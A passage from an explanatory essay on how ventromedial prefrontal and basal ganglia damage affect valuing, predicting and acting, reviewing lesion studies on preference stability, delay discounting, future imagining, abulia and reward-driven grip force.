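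To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask each question many times and look at the percentages. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, did this with 13 vmPFC patients, ten patients with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. The participants chose between artworks, brands of chocolate and gambles. For five items of each kind, they made every possible pairwise choice 15 times, usually over two separate days. If each choice comes from some sensible ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then for any three items the probabilities must satisfy

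*P(Italian over Thai) + P(Thai over Greek) − P(Italian over Greek) ≤ 1*

The waverer passes, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 is 0.7, but a man whose choices always form the same cycle fails, because 1 + 1 − 0 is 2.

None of the 13 patients significantly broke this rule for any of the three kinds of item. One patient with other frontal damage and some of the healthy people did, nearly always on the gambles. So vmPFC damage evidently doesn't make a person's preferences irrational in this sense.

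However, someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. The test can therefore rule out stable cycles, but it can't prove that the patient has any values. The raw percentages are better evidence of that. One patient chose the gamble he or she generally preferred between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Another was much closer to chance, choosing the generally preferred artwork between 53 and 73 per cent of the time. The strength of the remaining preferences seems to vary between patients, from firm to faint.

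Yu and colleagues also estimated how unsteady the choices were. Their model treats a decision as a running tally that drifts towards one option or the other, with random jolts, until it reaches a threshold. The jolts were larger in the vmPFC patients (0.12 on the model's scale) than in healthy people (0.09) or patients with other frontal damage (0.07), though the difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance. Nothing else in the model differed significantly between the groups. Larger jolts should produce quick mistakes, and the vmPFC patients did take less time than healthy people (4.8 seconds against 6.4) when they chose an item they usually ranked lower.

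Another result from Yu and colleagues makes it less certain that this problem is specific to the vmPFC. In a separate set of choices that each appeared only once, vmPFC patients went against their own overall ranking 9.9 per cent of the time, patients with other frontal damage 9.1 per cent, and healthy people 5.7 per cent. Earlier studies had found no impairment in patients with other frontal damage. Yu and colleagues suspect that these patients did worse here because the choices included gambles, which the earlier studies had not used. They also point out that no single patient in this group stood out from the healthy people, though three vmPFC patients did.

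Unstable preferences explain EVR's choices against his own interests better than they explain the evenings he spent unable to decide. Someone whose values waver should choose quickly but differently each time, which is roughly what these patients did, whereas EVR deliberated for hours without choosing. The orbitofrontal patients who deliberated for longer in the 2002 study resemble him more, but they reached normal decisions.

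### Harder values, effort and other people

Valuing artworks and chocolate bars may be too easy a task to show what the vmPFC contributes, since people can often judge the features of such things one by one and add up the results. In other things the features interact, as when milk or lemon alone improves a cup of tea but both together ruin it. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, taught 12 vmPFC patients and comparison groups the values of artificial objects with several features. The patients had trouble when an object's value depended on the particular combination of features, but not when it was the sum of the features' separate values. This could explain why lesion studies of preference disagree so often. It would also fit real decisions about people, since a charming manner has a different value in a friend than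 in a man who has just lost his job for dishonesty.

Other parts of the frontal lobes also contribute to comparison. People tend to choose whatever they have looked at for longer, even if they rated it lower beforehand. Vaidya and Fellows (2015), in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, studied this bias in 33 people with frontal damage and 27 healthy people. Dorsomedial damage exaggerated the bias, but vmPFC damage left it unchanged. Patients with vmPFC damage can therefore still gather evidence about an option while looking at it, or at least do so no worse than other people.

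The damage may even remove some biases. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, a 2021 lesion study, describes a betting task in which MJ, a patient with damage on both sides, had an advantage. Such patients tend to bet more under uncertainty, but heavier betting alone could not explain MJ's success, and the researchers think reduced biases may have helped. Although this result comes from one patient in one task, a person who had simply lost the ability to value things should not do better than healthy people on any task.

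Researchers have also begun to ask whether patients will work for what they value. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* (2016) reports that damage to the medial frontal lobe can make people either more or less sensitive to rewards, possibly depending on its exact location. The paper's explanation is that the basal ganglia calculate the expected reward and use it to energise behaviour, while the vmPFC adjusts this value to the circumstances. Messimeris and colleagues draw a similar contrast. After vmPFC damage, people move their eyes towards a reward with somewhat less vigour than usual, whereas damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, in the basal ganglia, can abolish the effect of reward on effort.

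Damage to the vmPFC seems to reduce effort for others more than effort for oneself. Lockwood and colleagues (2024) studied 25 patients with vmPFC damage, an unusually large sample for such damage, along with 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and squeezing a handle to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. When the reward was for someone else, the vmPFC patients were less willing to make an effort, squeezed less hard and earned less than either comparison group. The effect again depended on the exact location, as damage in the more medial part of the region made people less generous with their effort, while damage further to the side made them more generous.

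The test shows that the damage can lower how much a person values some outcomes, as well as make their choices less consistent. This might be a failure to store value, as though another person's gain had stopped being worth anything to the patients, but it is hard to be sure. How much someone cares about a stranger's reward is a matter of taste, so the test can't show that the patients got their own values wrong.

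### Storing, updating or comparing

Storing values is the least impaired of the three abilities. Patients with vmPFC damage learn which option is rewarded when the reward is reliable, rank artworks and chocolate in a sensible order, and, according to Messimeris and colleagues, report normal pleasure when they win money. Other regions probably store values too. Yu and colleagues suggest that the striatum and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, may let patients keep choosing by value after losing the vmPFC. The main evidence that the damage impairs storage concerns other people's rewards.

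Patients with ventromedial damage have the most consistent trouble with updating values, and not only in card games. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* reports that they keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it. They are also slow to revise their opinion of someone they have seen behave well or badly. The main doubt is about which damage is responsible, because lateral OFC damage may cause part of the problem.

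Comparison seems noisier than normal after ventromedial damage, but the effect is small, and existing experiments don't show whether the noise is in the comparison itself or in the values being compared. If a man's liking for Thai food changes by the hour, his choices will waver even if he compares the restaurants correctly each time. The noise in the model could come from either source. Yu and colleagues also raise the possibility that healthy people are steadier partly because they remember their earlier choices. An experimenter could ask patients to rate each item alone many times and check whether the ratings waver as much as the choices do. If the ratings stayed steady, the noise would be in the comparison.

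EVR went into a ruinous business partnership with a former colleague whom their company had fired. If updating was EVR's main problem, he may have formed a reasonable opinion of the man earlier and then failed to lower it when he heard why others distrusted him. Nobody tested this at the time. But this explanation predicts that EVR would have turned down a stranger with the same record, which a general loss of feeling does not predict.

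## Whether ventromedial damage really spares prediction

EVR could continue a story about a teller who hands over too much money, and three of the Iowa group's patients could say which decks were losing. Answers like these are the main reason to think that people with ventromedial damage foresee consequences normally and only fail to value them. But foresight in a real decision also has to be specific and unprompted. A man offered a business partnership has to picture this particular partner and his own empty bank account while he can still refuse. If the vmPFC helps to build that picture, damage to it impairs the world model as well as valuation, and these patients aren't cases of valuation failing alone.

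If the patients imagine consequences only vaguely, that could also explain their flat feelings, since a vague idea of bankruptcy frightens people less than a vivid one.

### Imagining next weekend

Bertossi, Ciaramelli and colleagues asked patients with vmPFC damage to describe invented scenes, such as a bustling market, and events in their own future, such as the coming weekend. The patients did badly at both, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. To check whether they were simply poor at describing things, the researchers also had them describe a picture in front of them and one they had just seen. The patients gave fewer specific details there too, but allowing for this did not remove their difficulty with imagined futures.

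Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, give figures for two small groups of patients. The examiner offered a cue word, and the person described a past or future event that it brought to mind. Scorers then counted "internal" details, which belong to the particular event, and "external" ones, such as general facts. These are the averages for future events:

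| Group | Internal details | External details |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Italian patients | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| 11 healthy Italians | 23.2 | 11.7 |
| 6 Canadian patients | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| 18 healthy Canadians | 28.2 | 25.2 |

The patients gave well under half as many internal details as healthy people. They also gave fewer external details. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only six Canadian patients it could easily be real. Patients like these apparently still know what weddings are like in general, but can say little about a particular wedding they will attend in June.

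Poor memory may be part of the problem. The same patients gave equally thin accounts of their own past, and seven of the 12 in the full study did poorly at learning a list of words. Eleven of the 12 had had a burst aneurysm, whereas EVR's damage came from a tumour and his memory was normal, so he might have imagined his future better than they did.

Other findings suggest a particular difficulty with the future. In *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage* (Ciaramelli, Anelli and Frassinetti, 2020), people imagined themselves at a past, present or future moment and judged whether various events came before or after it. The vmPFC patients had trouble only with projecting themselves into the future and recognising events that came later. *Scene processing following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (De Luca, McCormick and colleagues, 2019) mentions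 reports that such patients fail to imagine fictitious scenes but seem able to describe specific ones from their own lives. This conflicts with the 2021 study, in which patients' memories were thin, and the difference may depend on how much help the examiner gives.

In an earlier experiment that Ciaramelli and De Luca's team discuss, patients with vmPFC damage described a specific moment in as much detail as healthy people did, after the examiner guided them to choose it from a longer event. Even with this guidance, patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, gave poor descriptions.

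Ciaramelli and De Luca's team therefore favour an account in which the vmPFC and the hippocampus have different roles. The vmPFC would start the process by activating general knowledge about oneself and one's life, for example that one usually spends Christmas with a sister. That knowledge would guide the search for details, which the hippocampus would assemble into a scene. On this account, a patient with vmPFC damage has the details needed for a detailed prediction and can assemble them, but tends not to start the process.

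### Twenty euros now or forty in a month

Thin predictions should do most harm when a choice pays off later. People generally value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call *delay discounting*. A common formula is

*present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)*

where a larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose someone can have €20 today or €40 in 30 days. If her *k* is 0.008, the €40 is worth about €32 to her now, so she waits. If it is 0.08, the €40 is worth about €12 and she takes the €20.

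Fellows and Farah measured discounting in a second study from 2005, which Fellows later summarised. People chose between an imaginary sum of money now and a larger one 7 to 186 days later. Brain damage had no systematic effect on how steeply they discounted, whether it was ventromedial, dorsolateral or outside the frontal lobes.

The same study tested how far ahead people looked. Participants listed a fixed number of events likely to happen in their own lives and said when each would occur. Their time horizon was the time to the most distant event. All the groups with brain damage had shorter horizons than healthy people, perhaps because serious illness changes how people think about the future. But the 12 patients with vmPFC damage had significantly shorter horizons than the 26 with damage elsewhere. Fellows suggests that the vmPFC patients' shortsighted choices may reflect this shorter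 horizon rather than steeper discounting of rewards within it.

This would explain why the patients could do normally on the discounting test, which told them about the later reward. In ordinary life they would have had to think of later rewards themselves. However, the list shows only what a person thinks of unprompted. Someone who names nothing beyond next summer may still be able to describe his retirement when a relative asks about it.

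In 2010, Sellitto et al. found the opposite result for discounting. They tested seven patients with damage to the medial OFC, nine with damage outside the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. On average, €40 in a month was worth about €32 now to the healthy people but only €12 to the medial OFC patients, so in the example above these patients would take the €20. They were also more impatient about food and discount vouchers. Like everyone else, they were more willing to wait for money than for food, so they were not simply taking whatever came first. Yet on a questionnaire they did not rate themselves as significantly more impulsive than the other participants rated themselves, which fits the poor insight that often follows this damage.

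The location of the damage may explain the disagreement. In their later review, Sellitto et al. point out that some of Fellows and Farah's patients had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex that spared the medial OFC. They add that Fellows and Farah thought their discounting test might have been less sensitive than their test of future perspective.

A much larger study supports part of each result. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, compared 33 people with medial prefrontal damage, 17 with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people, and told them that one of their choices would be paid out. Both groups with brain damage were more impatient than the healthy people and did not differ from each other, so some of the impatience may follow brain injury in general. But when Su and colleagues compared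 the lesions area by area, impatience was associated with damage to two parts of the vmPFC and to the ventral striatum.

### Failing to picture the reward or failing to value it

Even if the damage makes people impatient, it is unclear why. Peters (2011), in *The Role of the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex in Intertemporal Choice*, framed the question as "prospection or valuation". Sellitto et al. describe both possibilities. Patients may be unable to picture the later reward vividly enough for it to compete with an immediate one. Or signals from the lateral prefrontal cortex that normally favour waiting may no longer adjust the value of the options, because the region that represents this value is damaged.

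People with hippocampal damage, like those with vmPFC damage, struggle to imagine detailed futures, but Patt et al. (2023) note that they choose normally in the classic tests of delayed reward. Poor imagination is therefore not enough to make someone impatient in these tests, so a fault in valuation is the more likely cause of impatience after vmPFC damage.

One weakness of the argument, which Patt et al. also identify, is that people in classic tests only read about the delays, while animals in similar experiments live through them. A person can choose between €20 now and €40 in a month by comparing the figures, without imagining anything. Normal answers on paper may therefore not show how that person would behave when tempted by a purchase if the benefit of saving were years away.

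Ciaramelli and De Luca's team tested the role of imagination more directly in their 12 patients and 41 healthy people. The imaginary rewards were small (€80 or $100) or large (€1,500 or $2,000), with delays from a week to ten years. Participants first chose without help. At least a month later they chose again. Before each set of choices, they were reminded of a personal event due at the same time as the later reward, such as an anniversary or an outing, and imagined it for 10 to 15 seconds.

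The reminders made both groups more willing to wait, although the researchers had expected little benefit for people who imagine the future poorly. On a scale where 0 is the steepest possible discounting and 1 is none, the patients' scores rose by 0.17 and the healthy people's by 0.26. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, but a further analysis gave only weak evidence that they were equal. The safest reading is that the patients benefited, perhaps less than healthy people did.

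The groups differed more clearly in how they responded to the size of the reward. Healthy people discounted large rewards less steeply than small ones, by 0.14 on the same scale, and the patients by only 0.01. The patients were abnormally impatient about the large rewards but not about the small ones. They could read the amounts as well as anybody, so they probably failed to give the larger sum extra weight, which is a failure of valuation.

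Putting these results beside those of patients with medial temporal damage shows that the two groups have different problems:

| Task | After vmPFC damage | After medial temporal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a future event from a cue | Few details | Few details |
| Describing a moment the examiner helped to select | Normal detail | Few details |
| Choosing between money now and later | More impatient in most studies | Normal |
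| Choosing after a reminder of a personal future event | More patient | No reliable change |

Ciaramelli and De Luca's team also use the last row to argue against a simpler explanation, that the reminders drew attention to the future or put people in a good mood. If that were so, patients with medial temporal damage should have benefited as reliably as everyone else. The team concludes that the reminder started the process of imagining the future for the vmPFC patients, whose intact hippocampus could then complete it.

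That conclusion is tentative because nobody measured how vividly the participants imagined the events. The patients had more trouble than healthy people thinking of events, and all participants could consult a calendar or a relative. The reminders also made the patients' choices less orderly. The patients were more likely than healthy people to value a reward more at a longer delay than at a shorter one, as if they had trouble combining the imagined event with the amount and the wait.

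Valuation may also involve more than one process. *Does ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage really increase impulsiveness?* (Mok et al., 2021) compared people's willingness to wait with their willingness to gamble. Among vmPFC patients, those who were less willing to wait were also more willing to gamble, a relationship that was not significant in healthy people or patients with medial temporal damage. The damage may make some patients more impulsive than others. Mok et al. say it is unclear how a single mechanism for valuing both delayed and uncertain rewards could produce this pattern.

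### A map that includes what nobody can see

A theory about the OFC raises a different challenge. In 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues, including Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Yael Niv, proposed that the OFC holds a map of the task. The map is made up of *states*, situations in which each choice has particular results. A driver can see that the light is red, but other states are hidden, and a person has to infer them from what has happened so far.

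Reversal learning has hidden states. In Fellows and Farah's game with two decks, the table looked the same before and after the experimenters swapped the winning and losing decks. A player whose map distinguishes "the left deck pays" from "the right deck pays" can treat a loss as a sign that the state has changed, and use what he already knows about the new one. A player whose map has only one state, "two decks on the table", has to lower his estimate of the old deck loss by loss, and do the same after the next swap. He would have no trouble in the first half of the game, because nothing hidden has changed yet.

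vmPFC patients show this pattern, and the theory explains it by a fault in the world model. The patient may value money and learn from each card normally, but he doesn't recognise that the situation has changed. If so, trouble with reversal is poor evidence that valuation has failed.

Nicolas Schuck and colleagues looked for such a map in healthy people in 2016. Their participants saw a face and a house in the same picture and judged whether one of them was old or young. Which one depended on earlier pictures, so participants had to remember information that was not on the screen. The task had 16 states. The researchers could identify hidden parts of the current state from patterns of activity in the OFC, more accurately in people who performed better. This shows that information about hidden states is present in the region, but a scan can't show that people need the region to use it.

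EVR's card sorting is hard for the theory to explain, because the sorting rule is also hidden, yet he had no trouble when it changed. Defenders could again distinguish revising a rule from revising what an object is worth, but that would narrow the theory considerably.

Fellows describes another result that a missing map does not easily explain. Patients had to learn which character in each pair of Japanese characters was more often correct. Those with vmPFC damage learned normally from positive feedback, but much less than others from negative feedback. It is not obvious why being unsure which state they were in would impair learning from errors but not from successes. The finding suggests a more limited fault in detecting that something has turned out worse than expected.

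The older view is that the region represents value. Fellows reports that some OFC neurons in macaques respond to particular rewards, and that their activity depends on what else is on offer and on what the monkey has already eaten. In human brain scans, activity in the medial OFC rises in proportion to how pleasant people find a smell, a flavour or a touch, according to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. In a study of 1,140 people, winning money or sweets activated the medial OFC and failing to win activated the lateral part. Messimeris and colleagues describe the vmPFC as encoding the worth of different options on a common scale.

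The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an option's value usually depends on the state. A deck, for example, is worth choosing only if it is the one currently paying. Some researchers therefore suppose that the OFC represents the specific outcome a person should expect and its current value, and that people need the region mainly when they have to work these out afresh. If so, a patient could rank familiar chocolate bars fairly well using values stored elsewhere in the brain, but have trouble after a reversal or with objects whose value depends on a combination of features.

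Fellows describes an experiment with rats that fits this kind of compromise. Damage to the OFC impaired reversal learning, but additional damage to part of the amygdala removed the impairment. The second injury should not have helped if the OFC simply stored updated values. The experimenters concluded that the OFC signals when an outcome differs from what was expected, which allows the amygdala and other regions to change what they have learned. Without the OFC, an amygdala that still holds the old associations may interfere with learning the new ones.

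If the compromise is right, ventromedial damage can't impair valuation alone, because the same tissue helps to predict an outcome and to set its current value. The brain may not process predictions and rewards in different places, even though a formal model can calculate them separately.

### Choosing a food after eating too much of it

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether a person or animal uses a prediction at the moment of choice. In a typical version, a rat learns that one lever brings pellets and another brings sugar water. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it wants no more, and offers both levers without delivering any food, so that it can't learn anything new. A rat that predicts the pellets and accounts for their present value will press the pellet lever less, while a rat acting from habit will keep pressing it because doing so produced food in the past.

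Reber and colleagues used this method in their 2017 study and found that vmPFC patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Schneider and Koenigs note that the comparison groups did not. The choice involved no money, long delay or social judgment that could complicate the result, and a person who is full of a food has an immediate bodily reason to choose something else.

Any of three failures could produce this choice. A patient might have forgotten which option leads to which food, which would be a failure of prediction. He might remember but still want the food, because eating it did not lower its value for him. Or he might know that the option brings crisps and that he is sick of crisps, without either fact affecting his choice. To tell these apart, an examiner has to ask the patient what the option brings and how much he would like it now. A patient who said that the option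 brings crisps and that he no longer wanted them, but chose it anyway, would resemble the three patients who named the bad decks and kept playing them.

### Knowing a fact, picturing an event and thinking of it in time

The phrase "know the consequences", which researchers often use about these patients, covers at least three abilities. The woman choosing a flat may be able to state that long commutes make people unhappy. She may also be able to imagine herself on a cold platform in January, missing dinner again. The third ability is thinking of the commute when she is about to sign the lease, which she may or may not do.

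Most adults with ventromedial damage can still state general facts, though some groups do badly on subtler social knowledge. They have more trouble picturing a particular future, but they improve when somebody helps them start. Few experiments have measured whether an outcome comes to mind at the moment of choice. An ordinary interview can't measure this, because the examiner's question brings the outcome to mind.

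Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, and Schneider and Koenigs describe a result in which vmPFC patients show both tendencies more strongly. One suggested explanation is that these patients react less to the imagined outcome of the gamble, so the sure amount influences them more in both cases. But they could react less either because they imagine the outcome less vividly or because they imagine it clearly and feel less about it, so the result doesn't show whether the damage spares prediction.

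EVR's history gives some reason to think that the consequences did occur to him. He mentioned them unprompted in the story about the bank teller. His friends also warned him about the disreputable partner, so his problem there was probably not just a failure to think of the danger. He may have disbelieved them, or pictured the ruin too faintly to worry. If not, he thought of the danger in time, but it didn't matter enough to him to stop him.

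## Abulia: a goal is known and valued, but action does not start

EVR went into a ruinous business and a marriage that his family opposed. People with abulia have nearly the opposite problem, hardly doing anything unless somebody tells them to. A French businessman developed abulia after a wasp sting caused brain damage, perhaps through an allergic reaction. At first he did almost nothing all day and showed no interest in anyone. Later he would buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television. He could still play bridge at a high level, but only when other people got him started. He was surprised by his condition but not bored.

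The case comes from *Auto-activation deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001). *Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) quotes it along with two others. One patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and, when somebody asked what he was doing, said he was waiting for a light. Another spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to start mowing, but the block disappeared at once when his son told him to move.

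The man with the mower had presumably gone out to cut the grass, and he was physically able to push the mower. He seems to have completed the first three steps of a decision and stopped before activation.

Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old professor he followed for more than seven years. The professor used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and fine cooking. Over a few weeks he lost nearly all his drive, and a scan showed small strokes in the head of the caudate on both sides. He could still do some of his teaching as a routine, but he had to force himself to get up, and he ate only "by principle". In the consulting room he sat silent and motionless until the examiner asked him something, then answered briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about all that time, he always said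 nothing at all had been on his mind.

A patient's report of a blank mind is hard to check, because a patient who doesn't bother to mention a passing thought would give the same answer. Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues instead woke patients with this condition from REM sleep, when people often dream. According to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013), patients reported dreams even if their minds were blank during the day. Their brains could evidently still produce scenes, so the daytime blankness may come from a failure to start thinking rather than an inability to think.

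The condition can be dangerous. Habib retells the case of a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in their Corsican village one morning to rest before she went home. They found her there after sunset. On another day she lay down under a beach umbrella, stayed there after the shade had moved, and got badly sunburnt. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* (2005) describes what seems to be the same beach incident and adds that she felt the heat.

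Mr. M dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he kicked only when he saw his daughter coming to rescue him. His case contradicts the same article's claim that patients like him cannot comprehend the consequences of doing nothing, if the magazine is right about what he was thinking. He told his family only that he hadn't wanted to swim any more. His case is also weak evidence about what the basal ganglia do, because he had two large tumours and only the larger is said to have pressed on them.

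### Five names for doing very little

Clinicians have several overlapping terms for people who do very little:

| Term | Typical picture | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Less interest and fewer actions towards a goal | Can be mild, and accompanies many diseases |
| Abulia | Almost no self-started action, speech or thought | Severe, and most common after damage to the frontal lobes or basal ganglia |
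| Auto-activation deficit | The same inactivity, often with a mind the person calls empty | Prompting restores near-normal performance |
| Akinetic mutism | The person is awake but doesn't speak or start to move | So severe that the person may appear unconscious |
| Depression | Sadness and negative thoughts, often with inactivity | The person suffers from it |

Apathy in the broad sense is common. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2019), in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, estimate that it affects about half of people with Alzheimer's disease and about 30 per cent of those with a major stroke. Akinetic mutism is rare and easy to mistake for unconsciousness. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism* describes a patient with large lesions in the inner part of both frontal lobes, whose prolonged unresponsiveness made it difficult to judge from behaviour whether the patient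 was conscious.

Telling abulia from depression depends largely on what patients say about their feelings. Habib's professor never complained or seemed bored, anxious or sad. But Habib cites a survey in which fewer than half of British neurologists and psychiatrists considered disorders of drive distinct from depression. The two can occur together. Le Heron and colleagues report that 38 per cent of people with depression are apathetic.

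Experts disagree more about auto-activation deficit. Laplane and Dubois separate it from the abulia that follows frontal damage because prompting makes their patients' behaviour, thinking and emotions normal. They think a patient with frontal damage still has trouble planning or reasoning after being prompted. Habib thinks the contrast between self-started and prompted behaviour is too sharp, since prompting sometimes fails. His patient, a professor, also did very badly on a card-sorting test that EVR had found easy, even though the examiner was there to prompt him. After 50 trials, he still hadn't found the first rule.

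Le Heron and colleagues go further and treat abulia, akinetic mutism and auto-activation deficit as other names for apathy. In 2006, Levy and Dubois had instead proposed emotional, cognitive and auto-activation forms of apathy, which may come from damage to different circuits between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia. Someone with the emotional form doesn't care enough about a goal to pursue it, while someone with the cognitive form can't organise the steps. Le Heron and colleagues find the division useful but say it is still unclear how the three forms correspond to normal brain processes.

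Researchers could settle part of this dispute by measuring how much prompting helps. They could record what patients with frontal damage and patients with basal ganglia damage do in an hour alone, and then how well they do the same things when prompted. If prompting restored normal performance only in the patients with basal ganglia damage, Laplane and Dubois would have good reason to keep their separate name.

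### A circuit that can break in several places

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who became profoundly inactive after poisoning that affected the brain. They had normal intelligence and few or no problems with movement, and stimulation reversed their inertia. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus. The professor's damage was in the caudate, as was the damage in a retired policeman whom Habib had examined with his colleague Michel Poncet. Habib and Poncet wondered why damage to different structures led to such similar behaviour.

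Habib proposes that the structures belong to one circuit, which runs from the anterior cingulate cortex to the ventral striatum, then to the lower part of the globus pallidus, the thalamus, and back to the cingulate. The amygdala also sends signals to the ventral striatum about whether something is good or bad. Habib thinks the circuit turns this information into action, so damage anywhere along it should cause abulia if it occurs on both sides of the brain.

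One of his patients had a stroke that damaged the right caudate and, several years later, another that damaged the white matter connecting the medial frontal cortex with the caudate on the left. The abulia appeared only after the second stroke, when the circuit was damaged on both sides, at a different point on each. Other patients had damage to the caudate on one side and the pallidum on the other.

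Damage to the thalamus can also disrupt the circuit. A 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes there went back to bed or sat in an armchair as soon as he was dressed, and stopped whatever he was doing when people stopped encouraging him. His memory and reasoning recovered over the next year, but he remained just as inactive.

It is less clear how often such damage causes abulia. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, Bhatia and Marsden (1994) collected 240 published cases of damage to the caudate, putamen or globus pallidus. Abulia was the most common behavioural disturbance, but movement problems were also prominent. Dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily and twist the body, affected 36 per cent. Since doctors are more likely to publish striking cases, these figures don't show what happens to a typical patient.

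Habib cites a series of 25 patients with strokes in the caudate, of whom 15 had abulia, some after damage on only one side. He suggests that abulia after one-sided damage may be temporary, which would make these cases consistent with his theory, but testing this would require following such patients over time. *Functional neuroanatomy and behavioural correlates of the basal ganglia*, a review of six case-control studies and two case reports, warns that natural lesions are seldom precise enough to assign a symptom to one structure.

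Habib and Laplane also disagree about what the broken circuit fails to do. Brain scans of Laplane's patients showed reduced frontal activity, so he thinks the damage leaves the frontal cortex underactive. The basal ganglia would then work rather like a general power supply, whereas Habib thinks they have the more specific job of turning an emotional response into an action.

Habib argues that if an underactive frontal cortex explained everything, the salesman's inertia should have improved along with his memory and reasoning. But blood flow to part of the salesman's medial frontal cortex stayed low all year, so Laplane could say that this part was responsible. The retired policeman is better evidence for Habib. The policeman made no plans, expressed no desires and didn't ask for food even after 24 hours without any, yet blood flow to his frontal cortex was not significantly reduced.

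### Squeezing a handle for money

On Habib's account, a person with abulia might recognize that something is worth having but not be moved to act. A clinical interview can't easily show this, because the interview itself prompts the patient. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) measured the response to a reward separately from the effort the reward produced.

They built on a 2007 experiment with healthy people, which Dobbs describes in *Unknown desires, the pallidum, and Parkinson's*. Participants squeezed a handle harder for more money, even when the picture of the money appeared too briefly for them to notice it. The pallidum seemed to be involved, so patients with damage there were an obvious group to test.

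Schmidt and colleagues compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit, who had damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides, with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in the striatum and often causes apathy. Everyone did two tasks that involved squeezing the same handle. In the instructed task, the experimenter told them how hard to squeeze. In the incentive task, the amount of money at stake varied, and a harder squeeze won more of it. The researchers recorded skin conductance at the same time.

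| Measure | What it tests | People with auto-activation deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Force when the experimenter sets the level | Understanding the task and controlling the grip | Did not differ from the Parkinson's patients |
| Skin conductance when money is at stake | Responding emotionally to the money | Did not differ from the Parkinson's patients |
| Force when money is at stake | Turning the value of the money into effort | Squeezed no harder for larger sums, unlike the Parkinson's patients |

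Each measure rules out a simple explanation for the failure in the last row. Patients with weak or clumsy hands would also have done poorly on the instructed task, and patients who did not care about the money should have shown a weaker skin response. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of a reward.

The incentive task also resembles the patients' lives in that they had to decide for themselves how much effort to make. Nobody told them how hard to squeeze, and their only reason to squeeze harder was that more money was at stake. In the instructed task, the experimenter told them what to do, as the son told the man with the lawn mower.

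Other results make it less likely that just any brain damage or illness would produce the same pattern. In *To engage or not engage*, people who had had strokes gripped more weakly than healthy people, but larger rewards increased their force to a similar extent, so a stroke alone doesn't abolish the effect of reward. However, depressed patients who did a similar task also failed to squeeze harder for more money, although they felt they were trying harder, so basal ganglia damage is not the only condition in which more money doesn't increase force.

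The skin conductance result needs more caution. The two groups of patients could have responded alike because both were normal or because both responded less than healthy people do. With 13 patients in each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference. Skin conductance also measures only arousal, so a patient might react to the sight of a large sum, or to the excitement of the game, without regarding the money as worth an effort.

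*Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026) tested 29 people on a similar grip task with both gains and losses. They squeezed harder when they could gain more or lose more, and the force for a large gain exceeded that for a large loss by only 1.4 per cent of their maximum. If people with auto-activation deficit also failed to squeeze harder to avoid losses, their problem would be with motivation in general, not just with rewards. That might explain why the woman on the beach did not act to avoid sunburn, nor Mr. M to avoid suffocation.

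Schmidt's result also shows that a bodily reaction to a reward is not enough to start an action. These patients' skin responded to the money, but the force they exerted did not change. The vmPFC patients in the card game, by contrast, chose readily without an anticipatory response. Schmidt's result is a problem for Damasio's account only if the account is read as claiming that a bodily reaction is enough. Damasio never claimed this. He supposed that markers influence a choice through several brain systems, and damage further along could leave the marker intact but without effect.

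### KD's response to reward, on and off dopamine

If the circuit from value to action is damaged but not destroyed, a drug might strengthen the remaining signal. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, tried this with KD, a 41-year-old man with stroke damage to the globus pallidus on both sides.

KD recovered physically within days, but his personality changed. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but now he asked no questions and gave short answers. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. After moving to a new flat, he never set up his music system, although he had been an enthusiast, because he "couldn't be bothered". Most days he sat at home until his flatmates came back and cooked. He scored 8 out of 12 on a scale of lost initiative and interest, where anything above 4 is abnormal. But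 he wasn't depressed on any of three standard scales, and his IQ was normal.

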